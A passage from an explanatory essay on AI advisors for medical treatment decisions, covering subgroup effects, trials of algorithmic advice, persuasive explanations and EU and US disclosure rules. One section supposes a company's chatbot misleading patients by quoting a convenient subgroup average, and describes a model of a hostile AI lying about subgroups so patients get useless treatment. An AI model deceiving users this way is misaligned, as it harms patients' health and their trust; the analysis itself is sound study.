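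Such a demonstration can't show whether real people make better decisions with the tool. It also illustrates the danger of trying one factor after another, which is the kind of search that produces false findings. The predictions depend on a causal model that an expert or an algorithm has to supply, and a polished display doesn't make that model more reliable.

Even experienced doctors can find the number of patient subgroups overwhelming. In *An Approach for Combining Clinical Judgment with Machine Learning*, Moler-Zapata, Hutchings and colleagues (2024) compared emergency surgery with alternatives such as antibiotics, using the hospital records of 24,312 people with appendicitis and at least two long-term conditions. They chose 48 subgroups to report from more than 500 candidates.

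On average, the alternatives gave patients 4.6 more days alive and out of hospital over 90 days. The estimates ranged from 21.2 more days for people with heart failure and kidney disease (95% interval 1.8 to 40.5 more) to 10.4 fewer for people with cancer and hypertension (29.8 fewer to 9.1 more). Six clinicians helped to design the display. They disagreed about whether to show all the results in one chart, which some found hard to interpret, and whether to order the groups by effect size or keep related conditions together. The researchers therefore built a chart that lets users select which groups to see.

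They did not recommend different treatments for different subgroups because they made many comparisons and the intervals were wide. They required at least 50 patients per treatment in each subgroup, but this doesn't guarantee a useful estimate. For an outcome that occurs in about half of patients, 50 people in each arm give a 95% interval that extends about 20 percentage points either side of the estimated difference. A tool that displayed such an effect as "17.3 points" would make it look far more precise than it is.

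### What users infer from a prediction

Many medical tools predict an outcome, such as how long a patient will live, instead of a treatment's effect. *2-Step Agent* (Nyberg, Tugnoli and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can mislead even a perfectly rational doctor. In one example, a model predicts that a cancer patient has two months to live. Stronger treatment might help this patient if the patients in the model's training data received little treatment, but palliative care may be better if they received the strongest treatment available.

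Their simulations model a doctor who uses a prediction to revise their beliefs about a drug. A simplified version shows what can go wrong. Similar patients in the past received 12 units of the drug and lived for 16 months, but would have lived for 4 months without it, so the drug added one month per unit. The doctor must choose between 10 and 20 units. The larger dose would add 10 months compared with the smaller one, and the doctor will give it only if they expect it to add more than 5.

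Suppose the doctor is right about the drug's effect but wrongly believes that past patients received 30 units. The model correctly predicts 16 months. The doctor infers that 30 units added only 12 months, or 0.4 months per unit. The doctor now expects the larger dose to add 4 months and gives the smaller one, so the patient lives 10 months less than on the larger dose. Without the prediction, the doctor would have given the larger dose.

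In the full simulations, the doctor balanced the prediction against their earlier beliefs, so their estimate changed less sharply. When the doctor held certain wrong beliefs about past treatment, outcomes were still worse with the prediction than without it. But when the doctor was wrong only about the drug's effect, the prediction corrected the mistake and outcomes improved.

Better calibration would not solve this problem, because a calibrated model describes outcomes under past treatment, not under a different one. An advisor can reduce the risk by giving the expected outcomes with and without treatment and stating exactly which treatment each assumes. The simulations used simple linear models and ideal reasoners, so they show that this kind of harm is possible but not how common it is.

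### Trials of AI advice

Algorithms have a mixed record of helping people make decisions. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) cites a review of 53 articles that compared people alone, an algorithm alone, and people with an algorithm's help. People with help performed best in only 16 of them. Nature Asia's *LLMs may not improve public medical decision-making* (2026) describes a study suggesting that language models may not help the public make better decisions in everyday medical situations.

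*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) reports what it describes as the first real-world randomised trial of how algorithmic risk scores affect judges' decisions. A judge in Dane County, Wisconsin, decided whether to release arrested people on their signature or require cash bail. The judge saw an algorithm's recommendation in randomly selected cases.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed about 1,900 of these cases. The judge's decisions matched the algorithm's recommendation 70% of the time when the judge had not seen it and 76% when the judge had, but seeing it did not significantly improve the judge's accuracy. Always following the algorithm would have been worse than leaving the decision to the judge, partly because the algorithm recommended bail for more people who would not have offended.

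Accuracy is hard to measure here because nobody knows how people who had to pay bail would have behaved without it. But random assignment makes the share of people who would have behaved well about the same in both sets of cases, so this unknown share cancels out when the researchers compare error rates. The disappointing result may reflect this algorithm more than advice in general, since judges can't gain much from recommendations worse than their own decisions.

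The effect of advice can also change as people get used to it. They may start to accept it without thinking, which researchers call automation bias, or begin to ignore frequent warnings, which they call alert fatigue. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic help and found that only 51 dealt with changes of this kind. They split the effect of advice into two parts:

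overall effect = immediate effect + habituation effect.

An AI advisor might prevent five wrong prescriptions per 100 at first but only one per 100 after a year, because doctors come to ignore many of its warnings. A short trial would miss most of this decline. Many trials also randomise individual cases, so the same doctor sees advice for some patients and not for others. This can bias the comparison, because advice about one patient may influence how the doctor treats the next. Wang and Baiocchi propose randomising the doctors instead. Some would always have the advice, some would never have it, and others would start or stop at different times. The last group would also show whether doctors lose skills by relying on the advisor.

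### When explanations persuade too well

Explanations are meant to help people judge whether advice is right. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, which *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026. They asked 623 people without medical training to decide whether skin marks were harmless moles or melanomas, a dangerous cancer. Each person judged 12 images with and without help from an AI model, which was right about ten of them.

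All participants saw the model's prediction and its confidence. Some also saw a heat map of the areas that influenced the prediction, images of similar cases, or a written explanation from the language model GPT-4V. The table shows how much each kind of help changed their accuracy, in percentage points.

| Help | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
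| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Written explanations made people more likely to follow the AI whether it was right or wrong. They still had the best overall result of the four kinds of help here, although the overall differences were not significant. Compared with a prediction alone, a written explanation raised results by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered them by 6.5 points when it was wrong. If people responded in the same way to a less accurate AI, written explanations would be better than a prediction alone only if the AI was right more than about 58% of the time.

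Accuracy alone isn't enough to judge whether the help is worthwhile, because missing a melanoma is much worse than worrying about a harmless mole. Most of the overall improvement came from recognising harmless moles.

The danger may be greater with advice about treatments than with diagnoses. A biopsy can later show that a diagnosis was wrong, but if a language model writes a plausible explanation for a subgroup difference that arose by chance, the patient may never learn that the explanation was wrong.

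#### Doctors and laypeople

Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care doctors on a harder task, naming skin diseases from photographs. The doctors' first answer was correct in 11.5% of cases without AI help and about 33% with it. Wrong suggestions had little effect on their accuracy, which the researchers attribute to the doctors' medical expertise.

This evidence is weaker than it seems, because doctors who are right only 11.5% of the time without help have little accuracy to lose. A comparison with 320 medical students, who relied on the AI more on the same task, gives the conclusion some support. But the title of another study, *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), suggests that expertise doesn't always protect doctors from false reliance.

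The participants who deferred most to the AI had been the least accurate without it. This is partly due to how the study defined deference. It counted people as deferential if they misjudged every image that the AI misjudged, and less skilled people are more likely to do that even if they ignore the AI.

According to Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, making users commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's suggestion might be more effective. The experiments provide only limited support for this, because although more people tended to defer when the AI's answer came first, the order made no significant difference to final accuracy in either group. Asking first may be more useful for treatment decisions, where patients could say which side effects they would accept before a recommendation influences their answer.

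### Giving advice only where it helps

Advice helps when someone would otherwise make a mistake and will follow the recommendation. If doctors already avoid the invented drug in group B, warning them achieves nothing and may teach them to ignore warnings. McLaughlin and Spiess therefore argue that designers should study the mistakes people make as well as which option is best.

In an online experiment, participants each made 25 hypothetical hiring decisions with help from one of several algorithms. An algorithm could recommend hiring, recommend against it, or say nothing. Participants did best with an algorithm designed on the assumption that people follow advice mainly when they are unsure. Participants using it did better than both people without help and the best algorithm alone.

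Giacchetta and colleagues reached a similar result with existing data on emails that might be fraudulent. Their method estimates when extra information improves a decision. People were right about 79% of the time without a machine's prediction and 76% when they always saw one. Showing predictions only where the method estimated they would help, and for at most 30% of emails, raised accuracy to about 81%. With higher limits, accuracy fell slightly below that of people who saw no predictions.

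They then ran two studies with 545 people, comparing this method with letting participants decide when to ask for help. Participants identified noisy images more accurately with the method (80%) than when they decided for themselves (77%). The email task showed no significant difference. This may be partly because participants followed the email advice 96% of the time when they had asked for it but only 85% when it appeared automatically. They probably asked when they were unsure and therefore more willing to accept an answer, so the gap doesn't prove that people resent advice they didn't ask for.

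Withholding information is harder to defend in medicine than in these studies. Every question in the studies had a correct answer, but the best treatment can depend on what a patient values. An advisor that hid a side effect because it expected the patient to overreact would be choosing for them. It is more reasonable to keep the first answer short and let the patient see the rest if they want to.

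### Fair use of group membership

Group figures can harm people who never asked for advice. In the earlier example, the invented drug's average effect in one ethnic group was only 4 points. A health service that paid for the drug only where the average gain exceeded 5 points would refuse it to everyone in that ethnic group, including the 60% who are in group A.

Rehill and Biddle (2023) argue in *Fairness Implications of Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Estimation with Machine Learning Methods* that when a model estimates effects for a person who will make the decision, it should provide the most accurate information possible and leave that person to judge what is fair. They think it is usually a mistake to adjust such a model so that its outputs depend less on characteristics such as race or gender, although this is a common approach to fairness. If group A were men and group B were women,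 forcing the predicted effects to be equal could produce an estimate of +10 for everybody and hide the harm to women.

Rehill and Biddle accept that fairness adjustments can suit systems that make decisions themselves. But a system meant to inform people can in effect decide for them. Some of Xu and colleagues' participants accepted whatever the AI suggested, and someone who does that adds no independent judgement about fairness. For patients choosing their own treatment, accurate figures still seem better than adjusted ones, since the adjustment could harm the people it was meant to protect. Rules for who gets a treatment need a separate check on who loses access and why.

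### An advisor that picks a convenient subgroup

Everyone belongs to several groups, so an advisor can mislead people with accurate numbers by choosing which group's average to quote. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, the invented drug's average effect on the 500 older patients was +4 points. The average for the 500 younger patients is +16 points because 450 of them are in group A. A chatbot working for the manufacturer could tell a younger patient in group B that people their age gain 16 points on average, although the drug lowers this patient's chance of recovery by 20 points. An insurer's chatbot could discourage an older patient in group A from taking the drug by quoting the 4-point average for older patients instead of the 20-point gain for group A.

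One safeguard is to set a rule in advance for how the advisor chooses a group, such as always using the narrowest group for which the evidence meets a stated standard. Auditors could then submit invented patient cases and check whether the advisor follows the rule even when the answer is bad for sales.

In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2025) study a more extreme problem, in which an AI may want to cause harm and can lie about subgroups. In their main example, a decision-maker knows that a risky treatment works for 40% of patients but doesn't know which ones. Treating a patient gains a point if the treatment works and loses a point if it doesn't, so without more information it is best to treat nobody. The decision-maker gives the AI a characteristic that divides patients into two groups, one with 40% of the patients and the other with 60%, and asks how well the treatment works in each.

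Suppose the treatment works for everyone in the smaller group, which is 40% of patients, and for nobody in the larger one. An honest AI reports this, and the decision-maker gains 40 points per 100 patients. A hostile AI reports that the treatment works for two-thirds of the larger group and nobody in the smaller one. Two-thirds of 60% is 40%, so this false report matches the overall rate the decision-maker already knows. If they believe it, they treat the 60 patients whom the treatment cannot help and lose 60 points.

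Giving the AI less information limits the damage a hostile AI can do. If the treatment works for 25% of patients, and the characteristic separates 1% of patients from the other 99%, a hostile AI can cause wrong treatment only in the 1%. To justify treating the rest, it would have to claim that the treatment works for at least half of them, which contradicts the known 25%. Less information also limits the good an honest AI can do. Fudenberg and Liang conclude that the decision-maker should reveal characteristics that identify rare groups with a high need for treatment, and leave everyone else in one group.

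This model assumes that the hostile AI has accurate information and that the decision-maker can't check its report. Researchers can test the AI's claim directly when trial data exist for a subgroup, so the model applies best to characteristics that nobody has studied. Withholding facts from an AI can also be harmful when those facts reveal danger. For example, an AI that isn't told about a user's kidney disease can't warn them about potassium. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) likewise finds that delegating some kinds of decisions to a moderately misaligned AI can be rational if it is accurate enough, but that delegating every decision requires nearly perfect alignment.

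### When to decline to give a subgroup figure

Sometimes the best answer to "what about people like me?" is that nobody knows. An advisor should not give a separate figure for a subgroup when:

- the estimate is too imprecise to say whether treatment helps or harms;
- researchers found the difference by searching through many characteristics, and no separate data have confirmed it;
- almost everyone in the subgroup was treated, or almost no one was, so there is no fair comparison;
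- membership of the subgroup only hints at something that the user could find out directly.

Suppose that 40 people with kidney disease took part in a trial of the invented drug. Nine of the 20 who took it recovered, compared with ten of the 20 who didn't take it. The estimated effect is −5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −36 to +26. This interval is too wide to conclude that the drug doesn't work for people with kidney disease, or that the disease makes no difference. The advisor should tell a user with kidney disease that too few people like them took part to know, give the overall result, and suggest asking a doctor whether the disease affects how the body handles the drug.

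Possible signs of serious harm should be handled differently. If two of those 20 treated patients had developed a dangerous heart rhythm and none of the untreated ones had, the advisor should report the two cases, explain that they may be a coincidence, and advise the user to speak to a doctor before taking the drug. It should not describe this as a 10% risk, because two cases are too few to establish a rate.

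## What laws and reporting standards ask of AI advisors

A law or reporting standard could make the developer of an AI advisor disclose three kinds of information about groups of people:

- accuracy by group, or how closely the system's predictions match what happens to people in each group;
- effects by group, or how much the recommended treatment changes outcomes in each group;
- harms, or what can go wrong, how often and for whom.

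The main EU and US rules deal mostly with accuracy and harms. None explicitly requires developers to report effects by group, although one reading of the EU's AI Act comes close.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's 2024 AI Act puts its strictest requirements on "high-risk" systems. Developers must give instructions for use to whoever deploys these systems, such as hospitals. According to the European Commission's *Article 13*, the instructions must state the accuracy users can expect and any known or foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. "When appropriate", they must also describe the system's performance for specific groups of people.

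The Act doesn't explain when this is appropriate, but it defines performance as a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose. For a tool whose stated purpose is to predict heart attacks, performance is the accuracy of its predictions. If the stated purpose is instead to prevent heart attacks by choosing the right drug, a regulator could argue that performance includes how many the tool prevents in each group. Developers write the statement of purpose themselves, so they could avoid this broader duty by stating a narrower purpose.

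None of this applies yet. The original date for most high-risk systems was 2 August 2026, but a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus postponed it. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) dates the change to 27 July, less than a week before the deadline. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates:

- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in listed fields such as employment, education and access to essential services;
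- 2 August 2028 for systems covered by EU product-safety law.

Software that recommends drugs will usually fall under the later date, because EU law treats it as a medical device. The amendments also include a mechanism for sector-specific relief (SRD Rechtsanwälte, *Digital Omnibus AI*, 2026), which could change the requirements for medical devices. Device law already requires manufacturers to state contraindications and side effects.

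### US guidance on decision-support software

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, but a 2016 law excludes some software that supports doctors' decisions. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains which software is excluded. The latest version, dated 29 January 2026, replaced one issued three weeks earlier.

To stay outside device regulation, software must let health professionals review the basis for its recommendations instead of relying on them. Katten's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh* lists what the FDA recommends disclosing for this purpose, including the intended patients, the inputs, how the developer built and validated the algorithm, and what remains unknown. The CITI Program adds that doctors should be able to tell whether the data represent the patients they treat.

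This information could help a doctor judge whether the software is accurate for a particular patient. But the guidance is not binding, so it doesn't require anyone to report accuracy or effects by group.

The FDA also chooses not to enforce device rules for some software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) gives a cardiovascular risk score as an example of such software.

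### US certification rules

Until 28 December 2026, the most detailed US requirements come from a programme that certifies electronic health records. The programme is voluntary, but Mintz's *HHS ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency* (2024) reports that more than 96% of hospitals use certified products. Since January 2025, a certified product that includes a predictive tool has had to provide a list of 31 facts about the tool, often called a model card.

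*Decision support interventions* (2024), the official text, covers the tool's intended patients, known risks, training data, validity and "fairness". It doesn't name a measure of fairness, but developers would typically compare the tool's accuracy between demographic groups. Developers must report fairness in data from the same source as the training data. Data from elsewhere would be a better test, but for that they may state that the information is not available.

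The text comes closest to addressing treatment effects where it requires developers to cite studies of how well the tool reduced deaths, illness or length of stay. Developers may mark this item "not available" too, and the studies need not give results by group. The studies would also measure the effect of using the software, which can be very different from the effect of the drug it recommends.

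A new rule, HTI-5, removes all 31 items. The US Government Accountability Office confirms the date in *Department of Health and Human Services*. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) explains that the rule also ends developers' duty to manage the risks of their predictive tools. A federal rule against discrimination in healthcare remains, but it does not require anyone to publish how well a treatment works in each group.

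### Which rules reach a general chatbot

Whether the AI Act treats a chatbot as high-risk depends on the purpose its developer gives it, not on every question people ask it. The high-risk list includes systems that decide who gets into a university, grade students, assess creditworthiness or price health insurance. A general chatbot that suggests a degree course or a pension fund does none of these. But a company that turns a general model into a high-risk product takes on the developer's duties for that product. General chatbots must still make clear to users that they are dealing with an AI system, but this disclosure does not cover treatment effects.

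In the US, the exemption for decision-support software covers only tools for health professionals. The FDA says its device policies still apply to software for patients and caregivers that meets the definition of a device. Whether software meets that definition depends largely on what the developer intends and advertises it to do. A chatbot sold for general use may therefore not be subject to rules that would apply to a medical app giving the same advice.

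Arnold & Porter's *ONC Final Rule Focuses on AI and Algorithm Transparency* (2024) concludes that the certification rules probably cover language models, but only if the developer of a certified health record supplies them to support decisions. The same model could therefore need a model card when used within a hospital's records but not when used on a patient's phone. After 28 December, neither use will require one. These US rules don't cover financial or educational advice, though other laws, such as those against misleading advertising, may.

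### Standards for research papers

Researchers who study these systems have their own checklists. Journals can insist on them, but a company that publishes no study can ignore them.

| Standard | Studies it covers | What it says about subgroups |
|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD+AI (2024) | Development or testing of a prediction model | Report accuracy, with confidence intervals, for key subgroups |
| CONSORT-AI (2020) | Randomised trials of an AI system | Adds nothing, but the general CONSORT checklist it extends asks researchers to report any subgroup analyses and separate planned ones from exploratory ones |
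| DECIDE-AI (2022) | Early tests of an AI system with real patients | Report the main results for subgroups chosen in advance |
| CHART (2025) | Studies of chatbots' health advice | None of its 12 main items is about patient subgroups |

TRIPOD+AI also asks researchers to describe the treatments that patients in the data received. Knowing this would help a doctor avoid misjudging a drug because of a wrong belief about past treatment, the mistake described earlier.

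CONSORT-AI and DECIDE-AI come closer to covering treatment effects, but the treatment in the studies they apply to is the AI system. Suppose a tool leads doctors to prescribe a drug to an extra 10% of patients, and the drug lowers those patients' risk of a stroke by 3 percentage points. The tool lowers the average risk across all patients by 0.3 points. Detecting an effect one-tenth as large takes about 100 times as many patients, so a trial of the tool is a poor way to learn how the drug's effect differs between groups. That evidence has to come from trials of the drug. For models that predict treatment effects directly, the PATH statement is more relevant than any of these four checklists.

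### A tool that recommends blood-pressure drugs

Imagine a tool that predicts a patient's five-year risk of a heart attack or stroke and recommends a drug if the risk is at least 10%. All the figures below are invented.

| | Most patients | Patients with a kidney condition |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted risk without the drug | 10% | 20% |
| Actual risk without the drug | 10% | 20% |
| Actual risk with the drug | 7% | 19% |
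| Serious falls caused by the drug | 0.5% | 2% |

The tool's predictions are perfect in both groups, so a report on accuracy by group would contain no warning. But per 1,000 patients with the kidney condition, the drug prevents 10 heart attacks or strokes and causes 20 serious falls. For most patients, it prevents 30 heart attacks or strokes and causes five serious falls per 1,000. A general statement that the drug can cause falls would be true but would omit this difference.

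Current and planned rules would treat the tool as follows.

| Rule | Accuracy by group | Effects by group | Harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, probably from August 2028 | Required "when appropriate" | Required only if "performance" includes preventing heart attacks and strokes | Foreseeable risks required |
| FDA guidance | Validation results recommended | Not required | Known limits recommended |
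| US certification until 28 December 2026 | Some measure of fairness required | Not required | Known risks required |
| US certification after that | Not required | Not required | Not required |

A developer could meet every requirement in the table without revealing that patients with the kidney condition gain only 1 point. The omission could be honest if the developer had never checked how much those patients gain.

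### The case for a duty to report effects

Accurate predictions are no substitute for knowing who benefits from an intervention. A developer can also choose to predict an outcome that makes its tool look fair. The California Department of Justice (2026) cites research by Obermeyer and colleagues on a tool that picked patients for extra care by predicting their healthcare costs. Black patients tended to have lower costs than equally sick white patients because they had less access to care, so the tool underestimated their needs. Even if its cost predictions had been accurate for both groups, it would still have chosen the wrong people.

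Hospitals can't easily discover such problems themselves. California's attorney general questioned hospitals about their algorithms in an inquiry that began in 2022. Many knew little about how their tools worked and relied on the sellers' assurances that they were unbiased. Some had removed race from the data but did not report checking whether this affected bias.

Nonalgorithmic suggests that hospitals write the 31 items into their purchase contracts. A large hospital chain could probably do so, but a small clinic has less bargaining power, and a patient using a chatbot has none.

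A 1998 US rule offers a precedent, as it required companies applying to sell a new drug to present data on the drug's effectiveness by sex, age and race. For drugs tested in this way, some of the evidence an AI advisor would need already exists.

### The case against

#### Weak evidence

A law that required developers to test many subgroups would produce many of the chance findings described earlier, and readers may trust a figure too much because the law requires it. If the law instead only required developers to report the analyses they chose to do, they would have a reason not to do any.

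#### Disclosure that nobody uses

In December 2025, ONC, the office that runs the certification programme, argued that clinicians lack the time or training to use model cards, and that there was no public evidence that even one doctor, nurse or administrator had opened one. It also argued that the model card requirement had not produced the expected benefits, that other technology companies faced no such requirement, and that removing it would encourage innovation. The requirement had been in force for less than a year at the time, so the lack of evidence is not very informative.

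The California Department of Justice replied that hospitals do want this information. It cited a survey by the Coalition for Health AI in which about 90% of some 150 respondents rated transparency as important. But the respondents were members of a group that promotes model cards, and their ratings don't show that they use the information. Nonalgorithmic argues more convincingly that the main readers were always the hospital committees that buy and monitor software, rather than clinicians at the bedside.

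Developers may also protect themselves with vague warnings, such as "effects may differ in patients with other conditions".

Such phrases are harder to use in records of what a system does. Nonalgorithmic describes a Medicare pilot in which an AI system in Texas approved 62% of requests for treatment. The figure rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed its decisions, which means they reversed more than half of its refusals. Campaigners obtained the government's records of these reviews through a lawsuit. The records don't show effects by group either, but a similar log could show whether doctors keep overriding a tool for the same kind of patient.

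#### Protected characteristics

Reporting effects by ethnicity requires data on ethnicity, and EU privacy law restricts its use, along with the use of health data. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that recent amendments to the Act extend the legal basis for using personal data to detect bias in some cases. It isn't obvious that the extension covers estimating a drug's effect, because a difference in effect may have nothing to do with bias.

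Published figures by ethnicity could also lead a health service to refuse a drug to a whole ethnic group, as in the earlier example. This is a good reason not to make protected characteristics the default list of groups. In the blood-pressure example, doctors need the figure for the kidney condition.

### A narrower duty

These objections are strong against requiring a separate figure for every group, but much weaker against requiring reports on only a few groups, named in advance, where there is a medical reason to expect a different effect or a serious harm. For each group, the developer would report the effect with its confidence interval and the number of people studied, or state that no reliable estimate exists. A developer could easily disclose that "only 80 patients with this kidney condition took part in the trials," and a hospital committee could act on that. A regulator would have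 to check the list of groups, since developers could leave out inconvenient ones.

This duty would suit a tool that recommends a few drugs, but not a general chatbot, which may discuss thousands of treatments that its developer has never studied. A regulator could instead require developers to test whether their chatbots pass on well-established warnings, such as the danger of potassium-rich foods for people with kidney disease, and ask about the relevant condition when the user hasn't mentioned it.
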